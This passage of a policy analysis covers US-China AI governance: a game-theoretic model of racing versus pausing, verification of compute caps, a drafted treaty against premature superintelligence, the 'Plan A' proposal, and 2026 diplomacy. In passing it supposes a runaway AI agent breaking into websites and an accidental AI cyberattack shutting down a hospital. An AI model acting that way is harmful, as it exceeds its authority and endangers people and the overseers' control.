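- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser is as well off as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how much the result depends on luck and not on capability.

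In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a state that races wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers.

Four outcomes are possible. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each would pause if it could rely on the other to do the same. In "Subversion" the leader pauses out of caution, and the follower uses the pause to overtake it.

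A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause if

*C* ≥ 6.67 × *W* × [1 − exp(−0.15/σ)] × P(rival wins) − 1

If it expects its rival to race, it will pause only if

*C* ≥ 5.67 × *W* × [exp(0.15/σ) − 1] × P(rival wins) − 1

P(rival wins) is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It matters because a state that would probably lose anyway has more to gain from gambling. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

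| Situation | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: depends on trust | Above 8.9 |
| The same, but σ = 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: depends on trust | Above 2.2 |
| As in the first row, but *W* = 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9: depends on trust | Above 5.9 |
| As in the first row, but one side leads by 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: leader pauses, follower races | Above 3.6 |

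When *W* is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a leader who thinks losing control of AI would be no worse than losing to China has a *C* of 0 and races. A leader who expects loss of control to cause human extinction would probably put *C* well above 8.9 and pause even if the rival did not.

An agreement is also more feasible if rivals believe that the winner would take less or that the result is less certain. Columnist Aditya Sinha notes that American officials encourage the opposite belief. Trump says whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead (The New Indian Express). Both remarks imply that *W* is at its maximum.

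A lead makes it easier for rivals to pause without trusting each other. In the last row, both states do so once *C* exceeds 3.6, whereas equal rivals need a *C* of 8.9. But equal rivals who trust each other can pause at only 1.6. A longer lead makes the follower slightly harder to persuade to pause, though racing is also less likely to succeed. Racing against a leader that pauses raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent with a lead of 0.2, but only from about 2 to 8 per cent with a lead of 0.4.

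The model may overstate the benefits of pausing. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe, so the model assumes that enough time solves alignment. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins. They also let each state choose only once.

They argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. Most of this comes from Western countries and predates 2025, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and their beliefs matter most in the Subversion case. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the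 United States and China are both speeding up their investment in AI, although both acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. This counts against the hope that fear will lead to a moratorium.

### What each side could check

Cold War rivals could co-operate partly because they expected to deal with each other for decades, so a side that cheated would face retaliation later. *Why I think pause is impossible*, a forum essay, argues that this fails for superintelligence, because the first to build it could become permanently dominant and escape retaliation. The objection is strong if a country can cheat and build superintelligence before anyone notices. If cheating takes two years and inspectors discover it in two months, the other side has time to respond. An agreement therefore depends on how quickly each side could detect a violation.

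Chips are the easiest thing to count. Governments could track new chips from the factory and look for older ones using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

It is harder to know what the chips are doing. Sinha writes that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the building could tell more, but they might also see commercial and military secrets. Chips that report their own use would reduce the need for inspectors, but the technology is at an early stage, and owners might tamper with the chips.

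Inspectors would have even less to count when progress comes from algorithms, and AI that improves itself could advance quickly without any new chips. Amodei proposes four increasingly ambitious levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement, modeled on the SALT agreements of the 1970s. Sinha objects that SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, while nobody has built an instrument that measures how fast AI improves itself. A waiting period like the one Amodei wants for American companies would be easier to check than a speed limit, since inspectors would only have to find out which model a laboratory's researchers were using, though they would still need access to the laboratory.

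The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect.

The test ban and the first SALT agreement both shifted competition to what they left out. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and after SALT they fitted more warheads to each missile. A limit on compute would probably lead laboratories to work harder on algorithms. Still, the test ban ended American and Soviet atmospheric tests, and SALT made each side's forces more predictable. An imperfect limit on AI could similarly gain time, but only if better algorithms did not quickly make up for the missing compute.

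### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction, and they would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, possibly for decades. Their rules depend on the total number of operations used to train a model:

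- up to 10²² operations, developers need no permission
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval and inspectors monitor the training
- above 10²⁴, training is illegal

The upper limit is low. OpenAI used an estimated 21 times the limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token of training data), even the first version of Switzerland's larger Apertus model used about six times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but a small country could not legally build another like Apertus.

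Under such an agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would pose little danger at first. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues also assume, three years later the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about four weeks.

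They therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so governments could look for violations by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

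The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which other powerful countries could join later. Each could also use its own spies to check on the other. Violators would face sanctions and visa bans, and countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips. If those measures failed, members could "disrupt" the offending project, which would carry the dangers of sabotage. Scher and colleagues think a treaty between only the two powers would not be enough, because another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

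Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty has large drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, some benefits of better AI would be lost, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their power to track researchers. They reply that the US government already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This is a good answer for people who think superintelligence is close, but those who doubt it can object that the treaty would restrict scientific freedom for decades to prevent something that might never happen.

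A pact not to race would also be difficult to end. Washington and Beijing would have to agree that researchers had solved alignment, and whichever government expected to fall behind once the pact ended would have a reason to deny that they had.

Part of the plan may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Amodei says AI is already speeding up its own development, so a treaty signed in 2027 might need more intrusive rules than the draft contains.

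### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a less restrictive proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks should happen, which it calls "Plan A". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Development would continue under joint supervision. According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would advance rapidly in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade at the level of a human genius to leave time for alignment research. Countries would then put millions of such systems to work.

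Each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and every member could verify what the others were doing. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, said about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. He said the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

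The agreement's most unusual feature is that, if it collapsed, each side would lose the compute it had built since signing. Each side might hold a switch that disabled the other's chips. Alternatively, the data centres might stand in other countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. A country would then gain less by breaking the agreement, as solving a prisoner's dilemma requires. But a government planning to cheat might seize or disconnect its data centres first. Governments might also fear that a rival or a hacker would use the switch during an unrelated crisis.

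The undeclared 1 per cent of compute is another weakness. By ChinaTalk's figures, the United States and China together have the equivalent of more than 30 million H100s, so 1 per cent would be about 300,000. If someone could gather these chips in one place and run them at half speed, they could match the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in about three days. Scher and colleagues warn that even a small share of unmonitored chips is dangerous if the absolute number is large.

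Kokotajlo answers that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is an advantage of Plan A over a complete halt, because a secret project would have to catch up with laboratories that are still advancing and have far more chips, rather than just surpass the best AI that existed when development stopped. But AI keeps getting more powerful under Plan A, so the plan relies on the inspectors being able to tell when development should pause.

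In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the system would not be "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and whoever settled disputes. He adds that the project acknowledges in its own assessment that many essential systems do not exist yet. His deeper objection is that monitoring can detect violations but cannot give a country a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change.

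His objection is right, but it applies to every arms control treaty, and some of them have lasted for decades. It is stronger against Plan A because the agreement would have to last through several American presidencies while the technology's military value kept growing.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments are far from agreeing to either plan. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a new formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

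At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced this in writing, but neither made clear which incidents would count or what it would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not slow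 AI development in either country.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Public reports do not confirm that the talks due by November took place.

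Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. That statement covers AI in general, while the more specific claim about military decisions rests on Bessent's television interview the next day.

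Bessent's description of the agreement is ambiguous. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which might allow it to act alone in minor ones. Neither government has explained what counts as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Both armed forces want more automation. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an Atlantic Council analyst told VOA that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

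Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. In his speech at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He seems willing to accept limited arrangements with China as long as they don't reduce the United States' lead. That would allow an incident channel but not a treaty that caps training.

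Chinese officials and state media talk more about co-operation, but they treat American calls for a lead as an attempt to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. They expected tighter controls, which they thought would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. It is also easy for the country that is behind to recommend co-operation, since a slowdown would give it time to catch up. Still, if the race is a trust dilemma, Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls makes it harder to persuade Beijing that restraint is sincere.

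Some specialists want to start with small steps. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises both sides to build confidence before they discuss red lines, and to keep export controls out of the safety talks. Such steps could show whether each government tells the truth about its incidents, but Amodei expects AI to become much more dangerous within a year or two, and the steps may take longer than that.

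Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They are unlikely to agree on new limits for AI there, because Trump said when he announced the summit in 2025 that its agenda would include "eliminating burdensome regulations", as quoted in TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* (2025).
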